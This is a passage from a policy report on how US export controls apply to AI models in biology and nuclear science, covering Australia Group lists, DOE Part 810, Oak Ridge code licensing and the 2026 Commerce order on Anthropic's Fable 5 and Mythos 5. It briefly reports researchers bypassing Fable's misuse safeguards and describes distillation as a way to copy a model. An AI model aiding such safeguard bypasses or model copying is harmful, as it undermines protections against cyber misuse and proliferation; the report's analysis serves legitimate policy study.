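Singapore is not a member of the Australia Group, although it attended an outreach session of the group's annual meeting as a guest in July 2025 (Australia Group, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's country chart, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, has an X for Singapore in the relevant column, so if the weights are under 1E001, the laboratory needs a licence to send them there, and so does the colleague in Osaka who wants to forward them. The 1E001 entry mentions a licence exception for technology, called TSR, but it covers only items controlled solely for national security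 reasons. If the weights are EAR99, neither needs a licence to send them to an ordinary research partner.

Brazil is also outside the group, so the laboratory would need a licence to show weights controlled under 1E001 to the visiting researcher from Brazil, even in its own building. It could email the same weights to Osaka without a licence.

| The weights are | Colleague in Japan | Partner in Singapore | Brazilian visitor in the United States |
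|---|---|---|---|
| EAR99 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Under 1E001, for a listed virus | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Under 1E001, for ricin or saxitoxin | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Going to a known weapons programme, under any classification | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The colleague in Osaka must also obey Japanese law, and the two countries may classify the file differently. The Australia Group defines technology as "specific information" necessary for a product, whereas the current American definition has dropped "specific". A government that applies the group's wording strictly could more easily decide that a broad genome model is too general to count. The group also excludes basic scientific research, which it defines by the aim of the work, while the American exclusion depends on whether the researchers intend to publish. A file from basic research that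 nobody plans to publish could therefore be free of control under the group's rules but still subject to the EAR.

The laboratory can therefore usually send a biological model to its partner in Japan without settling the hard question about 1E001. It should still write down its best answer and give it to the colleague in Osaka, who will need it if anyone in Singapore asks for a copy of the model.

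### What the Australia Group has decided about AI

The Australia Group is the obvious place to agree on a control for biological models, and it has begun to discuss AI. Its July 2025 statement, issued after the annual meeting in Sydney, reported that members had discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) used almost the same sentence after the June 2026 meeting in Paris. Neither statement announces a control on AI models. *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) puts slightly more weight on the danger in its account of the Paris meeting, referring to the proliferation risks of emerging technologies such as AI.

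The lists changed over this period, but not in a way that affects models. The October 2025 equipment list has one software control, which is the basis for 2D352. The group removed a virus in the March 2026 pathogen list. Almost every line of both lists still describes something physical.

Brockmann suggests that the pace is slow partly because the Australia Group meets at most twice a year, needs consensus and lacks high-level political support. It is also difficult to write a control while the technical features that would define it are still changing. For DNA synthesisers, officials could measure the length of the strand. There is no agreed equivalent for a genome model, and the attempt to use training computation for general models missed the biological ones almost entirely. Still, Brockmann finds that the group has been better than the other export control groups at agreeing on changes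 to its lists, and 2D352 shows that it can act within months when a government proposes a specific text.

President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, Executive Order 14292, deals with a later step, when a sequence is made into a molecule. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the May order required the White House science office to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and to replace the policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Several of these revisions were unfinished in December 2025. Screening could stop a dangerous sequence from being made whichever model had proposed it, even if the model's weights were public, but it does not determine which models a laboratory may send abroad.

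Under the 2018 law, if BIS identifies a class of biological models as an emerging technology, the State Department is supposed to propose it to the Australia Group, as happened with the synthesiser software. The group's next annual meeting is in Paris in mid-2027, but members can adopt changes between meetings if none of them objects.

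## Checking a nuclear model against the atomic energy rules

The main difficulty with a biological model is deciding whether an entry written for microbes covers a file of numbers. This is less of a problem under the nuclear rules, because the Energy Department's definition of technical data already includes algorithms and computer codes. Under those rules, the model's subject matters most. A laboratory can usually send a model of an ordinary power reactor to Japan and report the transfer afterwards, but it needs the Energy Secretary's permission to send an unpublished model of uranium enrichment to anyone abroad.

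Suppose an engineer at Idaho National Laboratory has trained a model for the Prometheus project, and a reactor researcher at a Japanese university asks for the weights. The engineer would be wise to start with the strictest rules, checking that the weights contain no Restricted Data, which is classified, and no Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which the department keeps from the public without classifying it. Then she turns to Part 810, which covers unclassified technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities. Last, she checks the EAR, which cover items with both nuclear and other uses.

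### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium with more than the natural 0.711 percent of uranium-235. Without the exception, the definition would cover data about every nuclear power station, but the government declassified most civilian reactor information decades ago. Much information about weapons, enrichment and naval reactors is still classified.

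Restricted Data is classified by statute, regardless of who produced it. In 2001, for example, the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser-based uranium enrichment process invented by a private Australian company.

The definition also has no exception for information worked out from public sources. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb without any classified information. Within three years they had a credible design, and the laboratory classified their report. A model trained only on public text could in principle produce such a design, which would be Restricted Data.

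The courts have hardly tested how far the atomic energy rules reach. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it.

A model's weights are not necessarily Restricted Data just because the model could produce some. Otherwise, many people could be holding classified files on their own computers without knowing it. The government has not treated commercial or open models that way, but has tested them instead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also administers Part 810, began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear weapons risks in 2024, and the two later developed a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. A national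 laboratory should also test its own nuclear models before releasing them. The tests require staff with security clearances and a computer approved for classified work, because a model that fails will have produced Restricted Data.

The Energy Department does not appear to have published a rule on whether weights trained on Restricted Data are themselves Restricted Data. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that it moved to a classified network, but running a finished model there is different from training one on classified data. It is safer to treat weights trained on Restricted Data as classified, because models can memorise training data. A laboratory that wants to share a model should therefore train a separate one on unclassified data.

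Part 810 authorisations cover only unclassified information, so they do not permit the sharing of Restricted Data. The government can share Restricted Data with an ally only under a separate agreement between the two governments.

### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) is narrower than its name suggests. Congress created it for the government's atomic energy defence programmes. It covers information such as the design of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them, and declassified weapon designs, but only when releasing the information could significantly help someone make a weapon illegally or steal or sabotage nuclear material.

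The exemptions narrow the rule further. CustomsMobile's *Information exempt from being Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* lists one for basic scientific information, meaning the results of research that aims at understanding rather than practical use. An older version of the rule, in Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. § 1017.6 Exemptions*, also expressly exempted information that is not the government's and information from outside the defence programmes.

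A model of a commercial reactor will therefore rarely contain UCNI. A model trained on guard schedules and floor plans at a weapons plant probably would, even if it were tiny and designed only to plan maintenance. The laboratory would then have to limit access to people who need the model, so it could not publish it.

### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad without the Energy Secretary's authorisation. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers civilian power stations because a reactor makes plutonium in its fuel as it runs.

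The activities covered by Part 810, whose text the trade website CustomsMobile reproduces, include purifying uranium after milling, making fuel, enrichment, reprocessing used fuel, producing heavy water, and developing, building or operating a reactor. For reactors, the rules cover only the vessel and what is attached to it, the equipment that controls power, and the parts that hold or touch the main coolant. A model that predicts faults in a power station's coolant pumps might therefore need authorisation, but one that predicts faults in its diesel generators does not, because generators and switchyards are not covered.

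Part 810 does not cover uranium mining. It also does not cover fusion reactors, except for certain systems that separate hydrogen isotopes. The partnership with Japan includes fusion but not fission, and most of the fusion models its joint teams produce will raise no Part 810 question.

The definition of technical data is the clearest guide in any of these rules to whether they cover an AI model. It includes blueprints, models and formulae, and also "computational methodologies, algorithms, and computer codes" if they could even indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material. The engineer therefore doesn't have to decide whether weights are technology or software, the question that makes the EAR awkward to apply. NNSA's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) lists even the use of computer codes as an example of assistance.

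Technical data counts as technology under Part 810 only if it is "required" for a covered activity. Part 810 does not define "required", whereas the EAR limit it to what is peculiarly responsible for a controlled characteristic. An engineer who argues that her model only speeds up a calculation therefore has less regulatory text to support her than a biologist who makes the same argument to BIS.

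Under the EAR, a foreign model can be exempt from control if the controlled American part is a small enough fraction of its value. NNSA rejects any such percentage for Part 810 and judges each case on its facts, including how much the technology matters to producing special nuclear material.

The rules exempt the Energy Department by leaving it out of the definition of a "person", but the definition includes corporations and every other government agency. Companies and other contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, so the Idaho engineer can't rely on the exemption just because the department pays for her work.

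### The generally authorised countries

The Energy Secretary has approved in advance most transfers to the generally authorised destinations listed in Appendix A, which include Japan. Sending ordinary reactor technology there requires no application. The department gives the example of sending light water reactor fuel specifications to a Japanese company.

The list has grown twice since the autumn of 2025. The Federal Register's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore on 24 November, the day President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission. In April 2026 the Energy Secretary approved Thailand, which brought the total to 51 destinations, according to NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Neither addition changed which activities are covered or introduced a rule about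 AI.

Because of these additions, a laboratory can send Singapore a model of a commercial reactor without asking for permission, but under the biological rules it needs a BIS licence to send a model that falls under the entry for pathogen technology. Brazil is also on the nuclear list, as CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810* shows.

A country generally needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States to be on the list of generally authorised destinations, but an agreement isn't enough. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) notes that China and Russia both have agreements, but neither is on the list. Mexico and Chile are on it only for certain projects.

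Under general authorisation, the laboratory must report to the department within 30 days of starting the activity, describing it and naming the recipient. It must also have the recipient's agreement to get the department's written approval before any onward transfer that general authorisation would not cover. The researcher in Japan could therefore forward an ordinary reactor model to Singapore, but would need the department's approval to send it to China. Once the recipient has the weights, control over their spread depends largely on whether the recipient keeps to the agreement.

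### Work that needs permission everywhere

Some subjects require specific authorisation for every destination, including Britain and Japan. The Energy Secretary decides each case individually. CustomsMobile's *Activities requiring specific authorization* lists enrichment, reprocessing, making fuel that contains plutonium, producing heavy water, and building or operating reactors or accelerator systems designed to make plutonium or uranium-233.

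The enrichment clause covers separating the isotopes of any element if the process can be applied directly or indirectly to uranium or plutonium. A model that optimises a laser process for separating medical isotopes could fall under it, even if nobody on the team thinks of the project as nuclear weapons work.

A second category, sensitive nuclear technology, also needs specific authorisation whatever the destination. It means non-public information that is important to an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. The department judges what is "important" partly by what the receiving country already knows and can do, so the same weights could count as sensitive for one country and not for another. This classification affects the conditions on a transfer more than the need for permission, because technology for those plants requires specific authorisation anyway.

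The Secretary needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The factors include the country's record on non-proliferation, how much the technology would add to its existing abilities, and whether it could get something comparable elsewhere. A laboratory would have a better case for sharing a model if foreign researchers already had one about as good.

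### Public information and fundamental research

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information or to the results of fundamental research, even on the sensitive subjects. Its definition of fundamental research resembles the one in the EAR but differs on review by a sponsor, a difference that will matter for models built with reactor companies.

The EAR allow a company to check that researchers are not revealing proprietary information it gave them. Under the NNSA guidance, university research is not fundamental if the university can't publish until a corporate sponsor has reviewed the results and removed what it wants to keep as a trade secret. A project could therefore pass the EAR test but fail the Part 810 test. If a reactor company had the right to review the Prometheus model and remove trade secrets before publication, the engineer would have to treat the weights as controlled.

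Academic modelling of reactors can still be free of control. In one of the department's examples, a university plans to model a proposed reactor design, continuing earlier work with a foreign-owned corporation, and will make all the results public. The department considers this fundamental research, but warns that the answer may change if the company begins to withhold results or the work moves into a subject such as reprocessing.

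A company asked the Department of Energy about giving a foreign customer seminars based on documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public databases. The department replied that public information is exempt, but that an analysis of it may be controlled if the analysis isn't public. A model trained on public documents might be a kind of unpublished analysis. The comparison is weak for a model that only finds passages in the documents, and stronger for one that combines them into design advice.

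### Foreign staff

Part 810 has a deemed export rule like the one in the EAR, but it is stricter about dual nationals. BIS looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the Energy Department considers all of them. The department advises employers to ask first about, for instance, an Iranian citizen who is a permanent resident of France.

A visiting Brazilian may therefore see an ordinary reactor model in Idaho under the general authorisation, but an Indian colleague usually needs specific authorisation because India is not on the list. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* sets out an easier route for foreigners employed at plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, provided they have unescorted access to the plant. This route rarely helps Energy Department laboratories, because most operate outside that licensing system.

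The laboratory has to apply under the rule only if the Indian colleague's job would give them access to the controlled technology. The application must describe the technology, the person's education and employment, and every country where they have lived for more than six months. The colleague also signs a promise not to use the technology for any military purpose.

### Waiting times and penalties

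The engineer can ask the department whether her model falls under Part 810, and NNSA normally answers within 30 days. NNSA's answer doesn't bind the department. Normally only a written interpretation from the department's General Counsel does, and that also takes about 30 days.

Specific authorisation can take much longer. Exporters had complained about the process for years before the department rewrote Part 810 in 2015, according to Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy*. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14299 required the Energy Secretary to decide each request within 30 days of a complete application. But the 30 days exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's agreement or a foreign government's assurances, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Mini-Nukes for Bases to Outpace Rivals*. The Energy Department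 doesn't control those steps, so a research team could wait more than a month.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rules was $127,973 per violation in the 2025 text, and it rises each year with inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a laboratory left controlled weights for 30 days on a server where an unauthorised foreign scientist was using them, the maximum civil penalty would be about $3.8 million. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation. The department asks for self-disclosure within 30 days and takes it into account.

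### Nuclear items on the Commerce list

BIS leaves reactors and their specially designed parts to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. BIS's own nuclear entries cover goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. One is maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in aircraft parts and suitable for the rotors of enrichment centrifuges.

For AI, these entries matter mostly in materials science. A model trained on unpublished data to design stronger maraging steels could count as technology required for a listed item, though a general materials model probably would not. BIS also treats some countries differently from the Energy Department. Its nuclear column is blank for Japan but has an X for Singapore, so sending the steel model to Singapore could require a licence, while sending the reactor model there could require only a report.

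### How Oak Ridge licenses nuclear codes

The United States already has a working system for sharing government-built nuclear software with foreigners. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has done this since 1962. Valentine (2024), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, reports that the centre has more than 2,000 packages and over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries. The centre distributed 5,027 packages in fiscal year 2024.

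The two most popular codes are MCNP, which follows simulated neutrons and other particles one at a time as they move through matter, and SCALE, a set of programs for reactor physics and for checking that stored nuclear material can't start a chain reaction. Engineers everywhere use them for safety work. They can also help design military systems, and *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2023) gives this as the reason they are controlled.

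To get MCNP, a researcher in Japan registers with a work email address and lists every citizenship they hold. They write a first-person statement of what they will calculate and for what kind of facility. The centre checks the person, the organisation and the purpose. Between 2021 and 2023 the usual fee was $950, though many researchers with US government sponsors paid nothing.

The resulting licence covers one person, one version of the code, one employer and one purpose, so the researcher can't lend the program to a colleague. System administrators need their own licences if they can open the files, even if they never run a calculation. Someone who changes jobs has to prove that they destroyed the old copy, and RSICC still asks for photographs of the broken DVDs.

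Citizens of countries on the Part 810 list can receive the executable program, which they can run but not easily alter. Foreigners who want the source code need NNSA's approval. People from countries not on the list may, in limited cases, use the program on a secure server without receiving a copy.

Two features would carry over well to scientific models. The centre records who has which version and why, so the government can trace a copy if something goes wrong. The centre also doesn't have to issue every licence itself, since a Japanese organisation, RIST, also licenses SCALE, according to ORNL's *Obtaining the Software*. Under the partnership with Japan, a Japanese institution could similarly license American models to local researchers on agreed terms.

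Valentine says the centre has distributed over 150,000 packages "without issue". That is encouraging, but it is the centre's own account. Valentine also says in the same slides that federal investigators have used the centre's records in several investigations of customers, but doesn't describe the outcomes. The system may be better at identifying people who misused a code than at preventing the misuse.

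SCALE's history shows that a classification can change. RSICC states that the Energy Department asserted control over every version of the code in February 2023, when thousands of copies were already in use. In slides from December 2024, Valentine said this was still under consideration and a formal letter was expected shortly. The exact date is unclear, but RSICC now treats all of SCALE as controlled under Part 810. A laboratory that shares a reactor model under the EAR could later find that the department considers the model nuclear technology.

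The comparison is limited because weights mix the method with whatever the model learned about particular designs, and no one can separate the two before sending them. A simulation code, by contrast, contains general physics, and the user supplies the reactor design. The centre even distributes the latest version of MCNP without its nuclear data files. Weights are also closer to source code than to an executable, because the recipient can retrain them. If NNSA applied its existing practice consistently, it would want to approve each foreign recipient of controlled weights, including those in Japan.

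### Three nuclear models

The table shows how Part 810 applies to three kinds of model, assuming that none contains classified information and that the second and third are unpublished and trained on confidential data.

| Model | Japan | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published search model trained on public regulatory records | Outside Part 810 | Outside Part 810 | Outside Part 810 |
| Fast approximation of a company's reactor simulation | Report within 30 days | Report within 30 days | Specific authorisation |
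| Model for running an enrichment plant | Specific authorisation | Specific authorisation | Specific authorisation |

Part 810 doesn't apply to a model like Atomic Canyon's Fermi, because its training records and weights are both public. This would still be true if the model were a thousand times larger. Part 810 might apply if a laboratory trained Fermi further on a company's unpublished safety analyses and didn't publish the new weights.

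Engineers call the second a surrogate model. A detailed reactor simulation can take hours. To avoid running it for every design, an engineer runs it for many combinations of inputs, such as fuel enrichment, fuel rod spacing and water temperature, then trains a small neural network to predict the results from the inputs. The network does not simulate neutrons, but within the range of its training cases it can give a close answer almost instantly, so the engineer can compare thousands of designs in an afternoon.

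Suppose the network has a million weights and is trained on 100,000 simulated cases for 100 passes. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^6 × 10^5 × 100, or 6 × 10^13 operations, more than a trillion times below the threshold BIS once set for model weights. A laptop could train it in minutes. But it is still a computational method for developing a reactor, and if the training cases describe a company's confidential core, it is hard to argue that Part 810 doesn't cover it. The engineer can still send it to Japan under the general authorisation if the company agrees. If she had used a reactor design from the open literature and planned to publish everything, the same network would be exempt.

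The engineer should also check the licence for the code that produced the training cases. RSICC forbids its customers to pass on variants of its software. A surrogate contains none of the original program, so it probably isn't a variant. But RSICC wrote its terms before that question was likely to come up, so she should get its answer in writing.

The third model might learn from an enrichment plant's operating records and recommend settings for its centrifuges. Its weights could well be Restricted Data, because the definition includes the production of special nuclear material, so the laboratory must rule that out first. If the weights are unclassified, the laboratory still needs specific authorisation to share them, even with Japan, and it would struggle to meet the conditions. An applicant has to avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the technology for designing or making enrichment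 equipment. The recipient must accept equipment and "enabling technologies" in a way that doesn't let anyone copy the facility without permission. A supplier can seal a centrifuge so that the customer operates it without seeing inside, but it can't seal weights in the same way once the customer has the file and can question the model without limit about how the plant works.

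## Orders that control one named model

A model that matches no entry in the biological or nuclear rules can still need a licence. BIS can write to whoever holds the model and require a licence for that model alone. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, because the requirement takes effect as soon as BIS informs the recipient. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first.

BIS has sent many such letters to US companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to cut off foreign access to two AI models made by the US company Anthropic. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according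 to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order 18 days later and no court ruled on it, but it is the best guide to what BIS might do if officials suddenly decided a scientific model was dangerous.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

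On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to export either model, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

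The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including competitors', could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right.

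On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Steptoe, it had also agreed to look for security flaws itself, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The commitments extend to future models, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, and Lutnick kept the option of reimposing a licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. An order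 about two models therefore gave the government some influence over Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Interim control of an emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817, the section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. That section also led to the control on DNA synthesiser software. It lets the Commerce Department use interim controls and cites, as an example, informing a person that they need a licence.

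That example is the government's best argument. Congress evidently expected some technologies to develop faster than BIS could write list entries, and it allowed letters to cover them in the meantime. A new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and whose safeguards someone has just bypassed, seems a reasonable candidate for such a letter. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) describes the government's case as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

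The main objection is that the department is supposed to identify a technology before controlling it. Under the statute, several agencies take part in identifying it and the public can comment. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The second question matters because a control on one company's model does little if foreigners can get the same help elsewhere.

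Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on licence applications. These statements about procedure don't explain how the two models came to count as an identified emerging technology under section 4817.

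A court might still side with the government, because interim controls would be nearly useless in an emergency if the department had to finish a public comment period before using them. But if the department can skip identification altogether, it can control any technology by calling it emerging. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a letter as a stopgap while the department carries out the full process.

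### The military-intelligence rule

The second ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach those countries' military-intelligence services.

Lutnick restricted every foreign person in the world, which is difficult to justify on this ground. A Canadian engineer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models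 made possible.

The government's best reply is that a narrower order would not have worked. Anyone can open an account on a public service under a false location, so a ban on users in China and Russia would mainly have stopped those who gave their true location. Some of the evidence for this comes from the R Street Institute, which opposed the order but points out that companies don't ask new users their nationality and that commercial software easily disguises a user's location.

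This reply is too broad, since BIS could use it to justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any sensitive online service. It also holds only if an order based on nationality would keep the model's help from hostile services, and the R Street Institute notes that an American could have queried the model and forwarded the answers abroad. Section 744.22 would be a much better basis for an order about identified accounts or customers than for one covering all foreigners.

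### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds let BIS control only exports, reexports and transfers of an item. If Anthropic had sent the weights to a company in France, there would have been a good argument that this was an export of technology. But ordinary users of Fable typed questions and got answers over a network. They never received the weights, so applying the order to them depended on treating hosted access as a transfer of the model.

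BIS had said otherwise in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it took the position that using software over a network is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied on them widely. BIS can change an opinion, but it would normally be expected to explain why, and Lutnick's letter was a poor place to announce a change because it was addressed to one company. The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's position on renting out computing power without creating a general control on access to models.

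For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute is about what "release" means. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a foreigner's ability to access technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology to them. On that reading, a user who sees only the model's answers has not received the model.

The government can respond that a user could copy the model through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training a second model on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS excludes object code from the deemed export rule even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

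The distillation argument is stronger for some scientific models than for a chatbot. A fast approximation of a reactor simulation takes in a few numbers and returns a few, so a partner with unlimited access could run it 100,000 times and train a close copy on a laptop. Even then, the first query doesn't reveal the whole model. A test for when a user has collected enough answers to reproduce the model would make more sense, but the EAR don't contain one.

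Another theory is that each answer can itself be controlled technology. This avoids the problem with release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it fits the June order badly, because Lutnick named the two models and did not specify any controlled answers. Rozenshtein writes that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as a precaution, and that justification depends on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough.

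The Treasury Department has used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict access to services over a network. Its sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. But the statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review it is an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order than the EAR.

### The Remote Access Security Act

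The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would largely settle the dispute about network access. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and impose penalties.

The U.S. *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters talk mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the definition isn't limited to chips. It could cover the colleague in Osaka who queries a model on an American server, and the Brazilian visitor in Illinois if the server is in Tennessee.

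The bill covers only items that are already subject to the statute, so it would not decide whether weights are technology. It would give BIS the authority to control access, but it would not automatically require a licence for every hosted model. BIS would have to use its new authority to impose controls.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025. Both bills were pending on 25 June 2026, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on either since.

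Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't yet have this power. The inference is fair but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts are wary of reading much into a bill that hasn't passed. The Senate sponsors say that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), which is weaker than saying the act excludes it. BIS's own opinions are better evidence against the government. Together, the sources support BIS's power to control transfers of weights much more strongly than its power to control hosted access.

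### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A court nearly had to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and lost access along with everyone else. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

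The government withdrew the order a week later. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on either legal ground or on network access.

Legion would not have been certain to win. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A challenger therefore has to show a more serious fault, such as officials exceeding their powers or violating the Constitution. Courts also tend to give the government leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out.

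An is-informed letter can be effective even if it might fail in court, because a company loses customers every day it waits for a ruling. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily before a release. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

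### 0Y521, a public alternative

BIS can also control an unlisted item quickly and publicly by adding it to the Commerce Control List under a temporary 0Y521 entry, where Y stands for the letter of the product group. Weights that BIS treats as technology would go under 0E521. In January 2020, BIS used the software entry for a program that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images.

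To use the category, BIS publishes a description of the item. The Defense and State Departments must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. Exporters then need a licence to send the item anywhere except Canada. The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it, but normally only if the United States has proposed a matching control to an international group. For a biological model, that would be the Australia Group.

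Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for frontier models once it knows which technical features concern it. Developers could then check their own models against the description. Officials would also have to decide within the time limit whether they want a permanent control. The licence requirement in the June letter, by contrast, was to last until BIS replaced or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

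The hard part of controlling a biological model would be describing it. Training computation would be a poor measure, as it was in 4E091, and a hostile reader might learn what to build from a precise account of the dangerous training data and abilities. BIS can avoid this by naming the model in a letter, although it could also keep a published entry narrow enough to cover a single model.

The temporary entry would also be stricter towards allies than the permanent biological rules. The biologist can send most weights under 1E001 to Japan without a licence, but she would need one under 0E521. The entry would not control weights that a laboratory has already published, and it would not settle the dispute about hosted access.

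### When the government holds the model

The EAR count federal agencies and laboratory contractors as persons, so BIS could in principle send an is-informed letter to the company that runs Argonne. The military-intelligence rule would be a weak basis for blocking a transfer to a university in Osaka, but other parts of the EAR fit better. Section 744.4 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to biological weapons work anywhere in the world, and section 744.2 does much the same for nuclear weapons work. If BIS had evidence of such a risk, a letter about a pathogen model's weights could therefore have a sounder legal basis than the one to Anthropic.

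BIS would seldom need to send such an order, because the Energy Department can tell its contractor not to share the model. The department can also close a foreign partner's account without proving that a query is an export. It can also tell the laboratory not to publish the weights, whereas an ordinary licence requirement leaves the laboratory free to publish them and so take them outside the EAR.

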